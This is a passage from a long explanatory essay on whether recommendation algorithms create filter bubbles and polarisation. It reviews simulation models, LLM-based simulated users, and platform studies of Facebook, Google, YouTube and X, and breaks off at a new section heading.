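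Now suppose her brother-in-law starts at −0.3, 0.6 away from her, and gets the mirror image of each feed. The feed of perfect agreement leaves them 0.6 apart, the mixed feed about 0.2 apart, and the feed that keeps moving outwards 1.6 apart. So agreeable content alone doesn't drive two people apart, though it may still do harm by preventing them from coming closer together.

*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) proved that if people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, the process can never polarise them, however strongly they prefer like-minded contacts. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody's opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme opinion already in the group. The paper therefore added biased assimilation, the tendency to give more weight to evidence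 that supports one's existing view, although experiments have often found this tendency without polarisation.

Other modellers have added a drift towards the extremes, repulsion from opponents, or sorting into groups. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) argues that whether personalisation polarises a simulated population depends on assumptions like these, and that researchers haven't tested them enough to say which are right.

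### Algorithms that bring similar people together

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a simple algorithm to the bounded-confidence rule. They simulated 500 people with random opinions between 0 and 1, a scale half as long as Ruth's. At each step two people meet, and if their opinions are within e of each other, both move to the midpoint. In the original model people meet at random. Sîrbu and colleagues made meetings between similar people more likely:

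chance of meeting is proportional to 1 / distanceᵍ

When g is 0, meetings are random. Someone 0.1 away is four times as likely to be picked as someone 0.4 away when g is 1, and about nine times as likely when g is 1.6.

With a tolerance of 0.35, everyone ended up agreeing if meetings were random, and separate camps began to appear only when g reached 1.3. With a tolerance above 0.4, the population always reached consensus, but the algorithm made it take much longer. Sîrbu and colleagues give a rough formula for a tolerance of 0.4, which implies that a population with a g of 1.6 takes about 140 times as long to settle as one with random meetings, so a real population might never reach consensus.

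Sîrbu and colleagues report that the algorithm increases polarisation compared with the same population without it. They also prove that every meeting that changes anyone's opinion reduces the total distance between people's opinions. When two people move to their midpoint, the gap between them disappears, and no third person ends up further from the pair overall. By this measure, two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75 are less divided than the random opinions at the start, with an average distance of 0.25 rather than about 0.33. The algorithm slows agreement or stops it partway, much as the feed of perfect agreement does for Ruth, but the population never becomes more divided than it was at the start.

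The effect of algorithmic bias also depends on where the simulation starts. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* applies a later version of the model to a real network of Italian Twitter users who argued during the 2020 European football championship about whether players should kneel in support of Black Lives Matter. When the simulation started from these users' connections and opinions, the same kind of algorithmic bias made the discussion less polarised.

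### Drift towards the extremes

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one reader and one news service, and their reader does become more extreme. Every article is either fully for an issue (+1) or fully against it (−1). The reader's chance of clicking depends on how well the article fits their opinion:

chance of a click = 1/2 + (opinion × article's position) / 2

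Ruth, at 0.3, would click on 65% of articles for rent control and 35% of those against it. The service keeps track of which side gets more clicks per article shown, and in the main simulations it shows that side 95% of the time. Each article then changes her opinion, whether or not she clicks on it. In one set of simulations, the rule was:

new opinion = 0.15 × starting opinion + 0.70 × current opinion + 0.15 × article's position

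The first term keeps pulling Ruth back toward her starting opinion, so her opinion settles where the pulls balance. With articles chosen at random, it settles at 0.15 on average. When 95% of articles favor her side, it settles at 0.60, twice its starting value, and the share of articles she clicks on rises from 50% to 77%. The service can limit this effect by showing the less popular side more often. If it showed that side a quarter of the time, her opinion would settle at 0.40, but she would click on only 60% of articles. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the service's success at getting clicks is closely tied to its effect on opinions.

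Much of this depends on the articles' positions on the scale. Every article is at one end, so even one that Ruth agrees with is more extreme than she is, and the outward-moving feed is therefore built into the model. If the articles were at 0.3 and −0.3 and everything else stayed the same, the same calculation would have her settle at 0.29, almost exactly where she started. The recommender would have learned her preference and given her a one-sided selection of articles, and links 1 to 3 would hold, but link 4 would fail.

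In the model, chance also helps to decide which side a user's feed takes, which the usual account of filter bubbles doesn't predict. Ruth's bias towards agreeable news makes a one-sided feed likely, but if her first few clicks happen to favour articles against rent control, the service may keep showing her those, and she then settles at −0.30. With these numbers, this can happen to anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9.

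Opinions can also become more extreme without any extreme articles. In *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, simulated people base their opinions on six arguments each and pick up new ones from others. Suppose Ruth knows four arguments for rent control and two against, and meets a neighbour with the same balance of arguments. The neighbour tells her a fifth argument in favour, which displaces one of her arguments against, so she is now more strongly in favour even though they agreed to begin with. The same process can make opponents of rent control more opposed. In this theory, a population splits in two only if people tend to talk to those who are like them, so a filter bubble could seriously worsen polarisation. The effect also depends on whether people still have new arguments to hear, which fits Sunstein's account of group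 polarisation and could explain why, in Guess and Coppock's experiments, evidence supporting their side hardly moved people who already had strong views on guns.

### Repulsion from opponents

In other models, people move away from views they dislike. If Ruth, at 0.3, reads a post at −0.7 and moves a tenth of the distance away from it, she ends up at 0.4. Del Vicario, Scala and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling confirmation bias and polarization*, built versions of the bounded-confidence model with this negative reaction, and one in which people cut ties to those they disagree with. Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, modelled choices, such as whether to wear a mask, that people make partly to be like their own side and partly to be unlike the other. In their model, the population polarises if people dislike the other side more than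 they like their own.

Repulsion, like the backfire effect, would mean that a filter bubble protects against division. Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that in a model with negative reactions, bringing similar people together could help a population agree. But in experiments people have rarely moved away from evidence they disliked, so repulsion is a doubtful assumption for opinions about policy, though it is more plausible for feelings about the other side.

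### Sorting into two camps

Petter Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) models polarisation as the result of too much contact with distant people. When people interact locally, they become like their neighbours, including those who vote for the other party. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, Törnberg gives the example of a Republican in Mississippi, who may be more like a Democrat from the same state than like a Republican from Texas. Digital media connect people to supporters of their party who live elsewhere. Local differences then fade, and people's other identities, beliefs and tastes come to match their party.

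This can happen without anyone's opinions becoming more extreme. For example, voters of two parties might also differ in four other ways, such as religion and taste in music, with the population split evenly on each. If none of these traits is related to party, two voters from opposing parties will share two of the four on average. If 90% of each party's voters come to have the trait typical of their party on each of the four, two opponents will share only 0.7 on average. Every trait is as common as before, but opponents have far less in common, which makes it easier for them to see each other as a different kind of people.

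In Törnberg's model, this happens even though each interaction makes two people more alike. The model therefore competes with the filter bubble explanation. It contradicts link 3, since people encounter more of the world beyond their own surroundings, and it is meant to explain affective polarisation rather than extreme opinions. If it is right, making feeds more diverse won't necessarily help. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg described the simulation as an attempt to capture a mechanism, a more modest aim than estimating how much polarisation digital media have caused.

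### Confirmation bias as a number

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, gave confirmation bias its own parameter, c. Their simulated users have interests in different categories of product. The match between a user and an item runs from −1 to 1, and the chance of a positive reaction is:

(1 + match)ᶜ / ((1 + match)ᶜ + (1 − match)ᶜ)

For an item with a match of 0.5, the chance is 75% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 2. The recommender shows more of what the user has liked, and each reaction strengthens or weakens the user's interest in that category. Tang and colleagues conclude that echo chambers are inevitable. They prove that the variety of recommended categories falls over time, at least when the recommender ignores the user's friends and users have no general tendency to be generous or harsh.

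But their parameter doesn't separate confirmation bias from having tastes. When c is 0, users like half of everything, whatever their interests, and those interests don't change on average. A photographer who rates cameras highly and saucepans poorly counts as biased in this model. Tang and colleagues also define an echo chamber as a lack of variety in recommendations, so a feed full of cameras would qualify. They also prove that users who share a strong enough interest become more alike, which is nearly the opposite of polarisation. The model supports links 1 to 3 by showing how taste and recommendations can narrow a feed together, but it doesn't include political opinions.

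Whether recommendations narrow users' choices in a simulation also depends on the rules for how users behave. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate online shopping. The simulated users bought some items from recommendations and others independently, and had some interest in rare products. Over time, individual users bought a wider range of products, while total sales became concentrated on fewer products.

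### When networks and creators change too

Most of these models hold part of the system fixed. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who also choose whom to follow. Each user starts with a random opinion between −1 and 1 and follows about 15 accounts. Users accept posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and move towards the average of those posts. Occasionally, they unfollow an account they disagree with and instead follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

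Zhao and colleagues compared an algorithm that recommends posts close to the user's opinion with one that recommends posts by people who share many connections with the user. Under the opinion-based algorithm, the network tended to break into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart, perhaps because users could always find a like-minded stranger to follow. This delayed polarisation but eventually made it more intense. Under the connection-based algorithm, opinions usually moved apart before the network broke up. Reposting spread posts beyond their authors' followers, but it also strengthened echo chambers by magnifying small differences of opinion.

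If real platforms follow the first path, an early study could find segregated networks with little polarisation and wrongly conclude that the segregation was harmless. But the model's algorithm is given each user's opinion and is designed to match it, and platform records are needed to determine whether real feeds favour agreeable posts.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) also models creators, who adapt to their audiences. A recommender that always gives users the closest match causes creators to form clusters, because each hears only from people who already like their work. The paper proposes a recommender that also considers the people around a user in their social network. Fewer clusters form when it includes more distant contacts rather than only close ones, but users are less satisfied.

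The trade-off follows partly from measuring satisfaction by how close a creator's opinion is to the user's own. Users in the model therefore cannot enjoy a good argument from the other side, or enjoy replying to a bad one. In Buder and colleagues' study, students were more inclined to reply to comments they disagreed with, so a recommender that counts replies might not face the same trade-off.

### Language models as simulated users

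Simple rules leave out most of what people do on social media, such as reading and writing. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) replaced the rules with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 500 users. Each user's persona was based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and the model added details such as hobbies. Users could write posts about news stories, repost, and follow one another. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts. The algorithm did not tailor the popular posts to the user's politics.

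Like-minded clusters formed anyway. Larooij and Törnberg measured them with the E-I index:

E-I index = (ties across party lines − ties within a party) / all ties

The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform. Showing the five outside posts chronologically instead of by popularity spread attention more evenly but did not reduce the clustering. Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning reduced clustering the most, but the index was still −0.74, or 87% of ties within a party.

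In this simulation, users' choices about whom to follow (link 1) produced echo chambers even without a personalised algorithm to amplify them (link 2). The simulation measured who followed whom, so it doesn't test whether the clusters changed anyone's attitudes.

It is also unclear how much these users resemble people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) had warned a few months earlier, in their review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, that language models tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group. A model that plays a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would. In the choice experiments that Hart and colleagues combined, people picked the agreeing article about 66% of the time. Following an account is a different and more lasting choice, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the simulated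 users' 92%, but 92% is high enough to raise the suspicion that the models exaggerate partisanship.

Language models may also have learned about echo chambers from their training text, so simulations that use them may only repeat what people have written about social media. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but those models may have learned the same things. Researchers also can't easily find out why a language model made a particular choice, whereas anyone can trace why Ruth moved from 0.3 to 0.8. The review found that many researchers in the field checked their simulations only by judging whether the behaviour looked believable.

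Comparing simulated users directly with people is a better check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 language-model users reacted to real posts from X. Adding posts with verified news to their feeds made them engage with news more. Relative to the amount of news added, the increase was similar to that in a comparable study of people. This is some evidence that such simulations can predict clicks and likes, but it does not validate simulated friendships or changes of opinion, which the claim about filter bubbles depends on.

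### Which numbers come from data

Most modellers chose their parameters, or tried a range of values to see what would happen.

| Model | Taken from data | Chosen or varied by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sîrbu and colleagues | Nothing | Tolerance, strength of the algorithm's bias, size of each step |
| Rossi and colleagues | Nothing | Weights on starting opinion, current opinion and news; how often the service shows the less popular side |
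| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing | Tolerance (fixed at 0.45); rates of influence, unfollowing and reposting |
| Tang and colleagues | Starting interests and social ties, from two product-review sites | Strength of confirmation bias, degree of personalisation |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Past purchases | How users choose independently, how often they follow recommendations |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Personas and news stories | Make-up of the feed (the language model supplied the behaviour) |

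Tang and colleagues use real data for what their users liked at the beginning, but they have no measurement of c, so the rule for how users change their minds is not fitted to data.

Marijn Keijzer and colleagues estimated the rule by which people change their opinions, as Keijzer explains in *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* (2024), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics. In two online experiments, they measured the opinions of 471 people in the Netherlands before and after showing them arguments about development aid and about tax deals with multinational companies. People mostly moved towards what they read, especially if they thought the source was ideologically close to them. There was weak evidence that they moved away only when the disagreement was very large. The effects had not faded a week later, unlike those in Coppock's experiments.

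When Keijzer and colleagues put these estimates into their model, less personalisation led to less polarisation. This is the best modelling evidence that a filter bubble could keep people's opinions further apart than a mixed feed would. However, it is only as reliable as the estimates, which come from volunteers recruited on Facebook and cover two issues in the Netherlands. The result also depends on the assumption that people who respond in a certain way to a few arguments will respond the same way to thousands.

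## Records of what users are shown and what they click

The modellers had to assume how a feed responds to its users. Researchers can check those assumptions against records from real platforms, which list the posts available to a user, the posts that appeared on the screen and the posts the user opened. They can use these records to test link 2, that the algorithm detects and amplifies a preference for agreement, and link 3, that people therefore consume more one-sided content. They can't use them to test link 4, because a log of clicks doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

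Responsibility for what a user reads is hard to divide. If eight in ten of the housing posts that Ruth reads favour rent control, the algorithm may have pushed the others down, she may have scrolled past them, or her friends may share few of them.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured all three influences for 10.1 million American adults who gave a political leaning on their profiles. They looked at links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, shared between July 2014 and January 2015, and scored each link by the average leaning of the people who shared it. The score describes the sharers, not the article, so a New York Times story counts as conservative if conservatives share it because it embarrasses a Democrat. Links to Fox News averaged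 0.80 towards the conservative side, and links to the Huffington Post averaged 0.65 towards the liberal side. A link was cross-cutting if it appealed mainly to the side opposite the user's own.

The researchers then worked out how much of the news was cross-cutting at each stage between sharing and clicking. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), a post for general readers, gives the percentages.

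| Share of hard news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Friends accounted for most of the drop in cross-cutting news between the first row and the last: 22 of 25 percentage points for liberals and 6 of 11 for conservatives. This narrowing happened before the algorithm ranked any stories. People mostly know their Facebook friends from school, family and work, so much of it is what Freedman and Sears called de facto exposure.

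Ranking lowered the share of cross-cutting links by about one more percentage point for each side. This made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting link that a friend had shared than an agreeing one, and conservatives 5% less likely. After correction for a link's position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on the cross-cutting links they saw than on the agreeing ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely. Bakshy and colleagues conclude that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. This is clearly true of conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's effect was, if anything, slightly larger.

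The correction for position matters because people click less on links further down. Without it, the fall from 22% to 20% among liberals is a reduction of about a tenth, compared with 6% after the correction. Rounding may explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that the algorithm tended to place cross-cutting links lower, so ranking caused some of the apparent effect of choice in the last row.

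Both effects are small compared with the odds ratio of 1.9 that Hart and colleagues found in the laboratory. The equivalent ratio on Facebook was about 1.2 for conservatives and less than 1.1 for liberals. A link from a friend comes with a recommendation, which Messing and Westwood had found could outweigh a source's political label. Readers also can't tell from many headlines which side an article is on. Clicks don't record everything users read, either. Users clicked on only 7% of the hard news in their feeds, but they could read the headline and summary of the rest.

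### Two objections

The study drew angry responses from other academics. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics on their profiles, and the researchers could interpret only 46% of those statements. The results therefore described about 4% of users, who may well read political news differently from those who don't state their politics.

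The Facebook researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample was 25% of active American adults. Their percentage and Sandvig's describe the same 10.1 million people. Sandvig counted them as a share of everyone with an account, while the researchers presumably counted them as a share of those who met their other conditions, such as logging in on most days. The researchers agreed that the sample was unusual, with more men, more frequent users and probably more interest in politics. In a preliminary analysis, people in the sample with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting news at every stage. This suggests that the study overstates how one-sided a typical user's news was, though the balance between ranking and choice could differ for people outside the sample.

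Sandvig also objected that the user's effect can't be compared with the algorithm's, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. He compared the study to asking whether smoking or coal mining is worse for people who smoke in the mine.

The algorithm also learns from the user, which makes the problem more serious. Suppose Ruth ignores economists in July, and by August her feed has stopped showing them. Under the method of Bakshy and colleagues, what she misses in August would count as the algorithm's effect. But her own clicks taught the algorithm to leave economists out, and the algorithm then gave one month of clicks a lasting effect on her feed. The percentages correctly describe one pass from sharing to clicking, but they don't measure how Ruth's news would differ if the feed had never learned anything about her.

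The 5% and 8% figures also come from a platform that has since changed. In 2015, the important question was which of their friends' posts people saw. According to *The Missing Link*, only 17% of the content on Facebook and 7% of the content on Instagram now comes from connections such as friends and followed accounts. When the software chooses most posts from strangers, friends can no longer account for most of the narrowing in what people see, and the earlier figures are little evidence of how the algorithm selects from this wider pool.

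### Facebook in 2020

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used Facebook's own software to estimate the leaning of every American adult on the platform, from 0 (left) to 1 (right), so they no longer had to rely on people who declared their politics. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month. A friend, page or group counted as liberal if it scored 0.4 or less and conservative if it scored 0.6 or more. A page's score was the average of the scores of people who followed or shared it.

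In the three months to 23 September 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Most of the remainder came from sources near the middle. The average conceals a lot of variation:

| Share of the feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Less than 25% | 23.1% |

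Whether this counts as an echo chamber depends on the row. Most users had a fairly mixed feed, and the figures for daily users were nearly the same. But the top row represents about 48 million people, and for explicitly political posts that group was larger, at 29% of users.

However, political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. In an experiment that Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same platform, users in the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day. At 6.9%, about 18 of those would be political, and perhaps ten of the 18 would come from like-minded sources. The other posts from like-minded sources would be nonpolitical, such as a left-wing cousin's holiday photographs. Nyhan and colleagues think such posts might still strengthen political identity, and they may be right, but holiday photographs don't contain the one-sided arguments that Sunstein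 worried about.

These figures support part of link 3, since people do see far more from their own side than from the other, but they don't show why. The 50.4% combines the effects of friendship, joining groups, following pages, and ranking, and nobody can separate these effects without a comparison feed.

### Did ranking make the news more segregated?

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) compared the political news that 208 million American users could have seen in their feeds, the news that did appear, and the news they engaged with. Segregation, the extent to which liberals and conservatives have different news, was already high in the news they could have seen. It was higher in the news that appeared and highest in the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost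 entirely conservative audience, but no comparable part had an almost entirely liberal one.

The rise from available news to displayed news looks like link 2, and the further rise with engagement looks like link 1. But *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, disputes that ranking increased segregation overall in these data. A longer version of the argument, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, appears on the website of Solomon Messing, who worked on the 2015 study.

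Researchers disagree about whether to analyse whole websites or individual stories. Suppose a newspaper's site publishes two columnists, one whose readers are 90% liberal and one whose readers are 10% liberal, and hardly anyone reads both. The site as a whole appears to have a perfectly mixed audience. Analysing whole websites therefore tends to understate segregation, and it can also misrepresent how segregation changes from one stage to the next.

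The two sides also use different comparisons. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites a result from the project's experiments, in which ranking reduced people's exposure to political posts from like-minded sources relative to a chronological feed. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the ranked feed with all the available posts. Both could be right. If partisan pages post forty times a day, they will crowd a chronological feed, and a ranking algorithm could show fewer of their posts while still favouring the user's side more than a random draw from all the available posts would. The chronological feed is the better comparison for predicting what would happen if a platform switched off its ranking.

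### News across the web and on television

People also get news elsewhere, as Ruth does from the evening news and her brother-in-law. Andrew Guess's *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) examined records of the websites that samples of Americans visited in 2015 and 2016. Most people in both parties read fairly moderate sources, and mainstream news sites and portals made up about a quarter of their media diets. The two parties' diets overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016. But a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

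Guess scored whole websites, so some of this moderation may be an illusion. Two people who read different columnists in the same newspaper would get the same score. Sport and weather can also make someone's reading look more balanced than their politics, which is why *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* separated political from non-political news in its study of browsing in Europe and the United States. Browser records also tend to miss what people see inside phone apps, where they do much of their scrolling.

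Television is a useful comparison because it has no feed algorithm. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* estimates that about 17% of Americans had a segregated news diet through television between 2016 and 2019, compared with roughly 4% online. Online, people aged 55 or over were five times as likely as those under 25 to be in a segregated right-leaning audience, although they were much less likely to get their news online. If personalised feeds were the main cause of one-sided diets, one would expect both patterns to be reversed. Television viewers can get a thoroughly partisan diet through link 1 alone.

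### Comparing search results with clicks

Researchers can also compare what a system shows users with what they choose. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news...*, a study of Google Search. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which results Google showed them, which ones they clicked, and which other sites they visited.

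In both years, the news sources that volunteers followed from Google's results matched their politics more closely than the sources Google showed them. Their overall browsing was also more partisan than their search results. This supports link 1 and counts against link 2, at least for Google, because if Google's ranking were what narrowed people's news, the results it showed should have been at least as partisan as the ones people followed.

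The volunteers also chose the search terms, and Leung and Urminsky found that the terms people choose lean slightly towards what they already believe. The small slant in the results may therefore have come from the searchers rather than the search engine.

### Bots that copy a viewer

YouTube is a harder case because it recommends another video after each one a person watches. Critics feared that these recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Audits that used automated accounts, or bots, to follow the recommendations found some political bias. But a viewer who ignored every recommendation might have watched equally biased videos, so it is hard to judge the effect of the recommendations without comparing the bots' results with what such a viewer would watch.

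For the experiment in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues picked the viewing histories of 125 people from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of the 125, 32 watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right news. Far-right viewers account for only about 1% of histories, so the researchers included a larger share of them.

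1. Four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three chose their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.
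4. The researchers scored how partisan each bot's videos were and took the difference:

user's preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

If the difference is positive, the person watched more partisan material than the recommendations alone would have supplied. It was positive for all three kinds of recommendation and largest on the homepage. It also grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history, but was small for viewers of centrist news. The difference did not change as the bots went further into their 60 videos, as it should have if each recommended video were slightly more extreme than the last.

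In another experiment, bots that had watched far-right news switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before it. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots that had watched 120. So YouTube adapts to its users, as link 2 requires, but it also stops recommending partisan videos fairly quickly once a person stops watching them.

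This is the most careful separation of user from algorithm so far, but it doesn't show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. The real person watched the 60 later videos on ordinary YouTube, with recommendations on the screen. If such a viewer keeps choosing the most partisan of the 15 videos on offer, the control bot will look more partisan than a bot that picks at random, and the whole difference will count as the viewer's preference, even though the recommender supplied every one of those videos. Years of recommendations may also have helped form that preference. The experiment does rule out the simplest form of the rabbit hole, in which a passive viewer drifts to the extremes by accepting whatever comes next.

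In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube between July and December 2020 and what the site recommended to them. About 15% watched something from an "alternative" channel, such as an anti-woke commentator's, and 6% watched something from an extremist one.

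Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent watching extremist channels. Subscribers to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos and 85% of views of extremist ones. Only 3% of the people who did not already subscribe to such channels watched one of their videos because YouTube had recommended it.

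Heavy viewers also tended to have scored high on hostility to women in a 2018 survey, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing. This order suggests that attitudes led to viewing, but it isn't conclusive. Chen and colleagues note that some of these people may have been watching the same channels before 2018, when YouTube had not yet changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline material. They also warn that 3% is a lower bound, and that even a low rate affects many people on a platform of YouTube's size.

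These recommendations were common for people already watching such videos. Of the recommendations shown beside alternative videos, 48% were for other alternative videos, and of those shown beside extremist videos, 41% were for other extremist videos. The chain from link 1 to link 3 therefore seems to work as described for a small group who seek this material out. Viewing records can't show whether this chain makes them more extreme than their subscriptions alone would.

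### A feed that favours what people argue with

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on an assumption shared by everyone in these disputes, that if an algorithm amplifies anything, it amplifies what people like. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and independence. They also installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they have chosen to follow, and their "For You" feed, which contains posts selected by X.

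A language model that the researchers had trained on human judgements then rated the values each post expressed. For each value, they estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the For You feed. They then compared the order of those estimates with each user's own ranking of the values. A negative correlation means that the two orders tended to be opposed.

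| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about the same as Republicans | about the same as Democrats | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 | |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 | |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to favour posts that did not. It promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. Users underestimated the mismatch, as Pariser might have expected, but he had in mind algorithms that favour posts matching users' values.

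Epstein and colleagues think replies are the reason. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies they recorded, but in the code that X published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose Ruth likes 5% of the posts that share her outlook and 1% of those that don't, and replies to 0.1% of the former and 0.3% of the latter. On likes alone, agreeable posts score five times as high. With replies at 27 times the weight, agreeable posts score 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 and disagreeable ones score 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, so her feed favors the disagreeable ones. One would expect this result if users behave like the German students, who preferred to read comments they agreed with but to answer comments they didn't.

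If this is right, the problem with link 2 is that the algorithm detects and amplifies users' tendency to argue rather than their confirmation bias. A feed that learned mainly from replies would work against confirmation bias, even if that bias were as strong as its proponents say.

### How strong is the evidence about replies?

Some accounts of the study make stronger claims than the paper does. In a Conversation article reprinted by Stuff, members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the reverse for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of engagement, and it leaves the proposed mechanism to future experiments.

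The engagement data are also limited, covering a single day and 961 actions by 149 people. The 6.8% that were replies come to only about 65, too few to say much about how Democrats and Republicans differ in what they reply to.

The same result could arise even if the algorithm had learned nothing about individual users. Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared every user's values with a single set of estimates for the whole platform. If so, an algorithm that promoted posts about tradition and security to everybody would produce this result. Most people who care more about kindness than about rules would find the feed out of line with their values, and the mismatch would be greater among Democrats if fewer of them rank tradition highly. The study's platform-wide figures are consistent with this, since the posts that got the most engagement from all users expressed values closer to those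 of Republicans. To test the explanation based on replies, researchers would have to change how often similar people reply to posts they dislike, or how much the replies count, and see whether their feeds diverge.

The gap between the parties is better established than its cause. The gap appeared again in a preregistered replication, where the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. So the finding that the algorithm works against users' values is solid for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to respond to what they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

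### Values and political opinions

Even if the explanation based on replies is correct, X may not be showing people the other side's politics. A value is a broad priority, and people on either side can appeal to the same one. Ruth, for example, might rank caring near the top of her values and obeying rules near the bottom. A post from a tenants' union demanding the prosecution of landlords who break the law appeals to rules, so it would count as out of line with her values even though she agrees with it. A post from an economist saying that rent control leaves young families with nowhere to live appeals to care, but Ruth would still want to argue with it.

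A feed can therefore clash with a person's values but agree with their politics, for instance if it is full of political allies complaining about crime or the other party's contempt for the law. The study didn't score the political slant of posts, so its correlations can't be compared directly with the percentages of cross-cutting news on Facebook. It also measured how X selected posts from accounts that people already followed, while the For You feed adds posts from accounts they don't follow.

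X has since changed the feed, according to Nikita Bier, its former head of product. After the study came out in August 2026, Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and said that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". The company had recently multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 when the post comes from a friend, and Bier said this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its earlier level. 404 Media's report gives no data for that figure. If the change works as described, it may bring the feed closer to the one Pariser feared, because the accounts people follow on X tend to share their values.

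## Experiments that change the political slant of what people watch and follow

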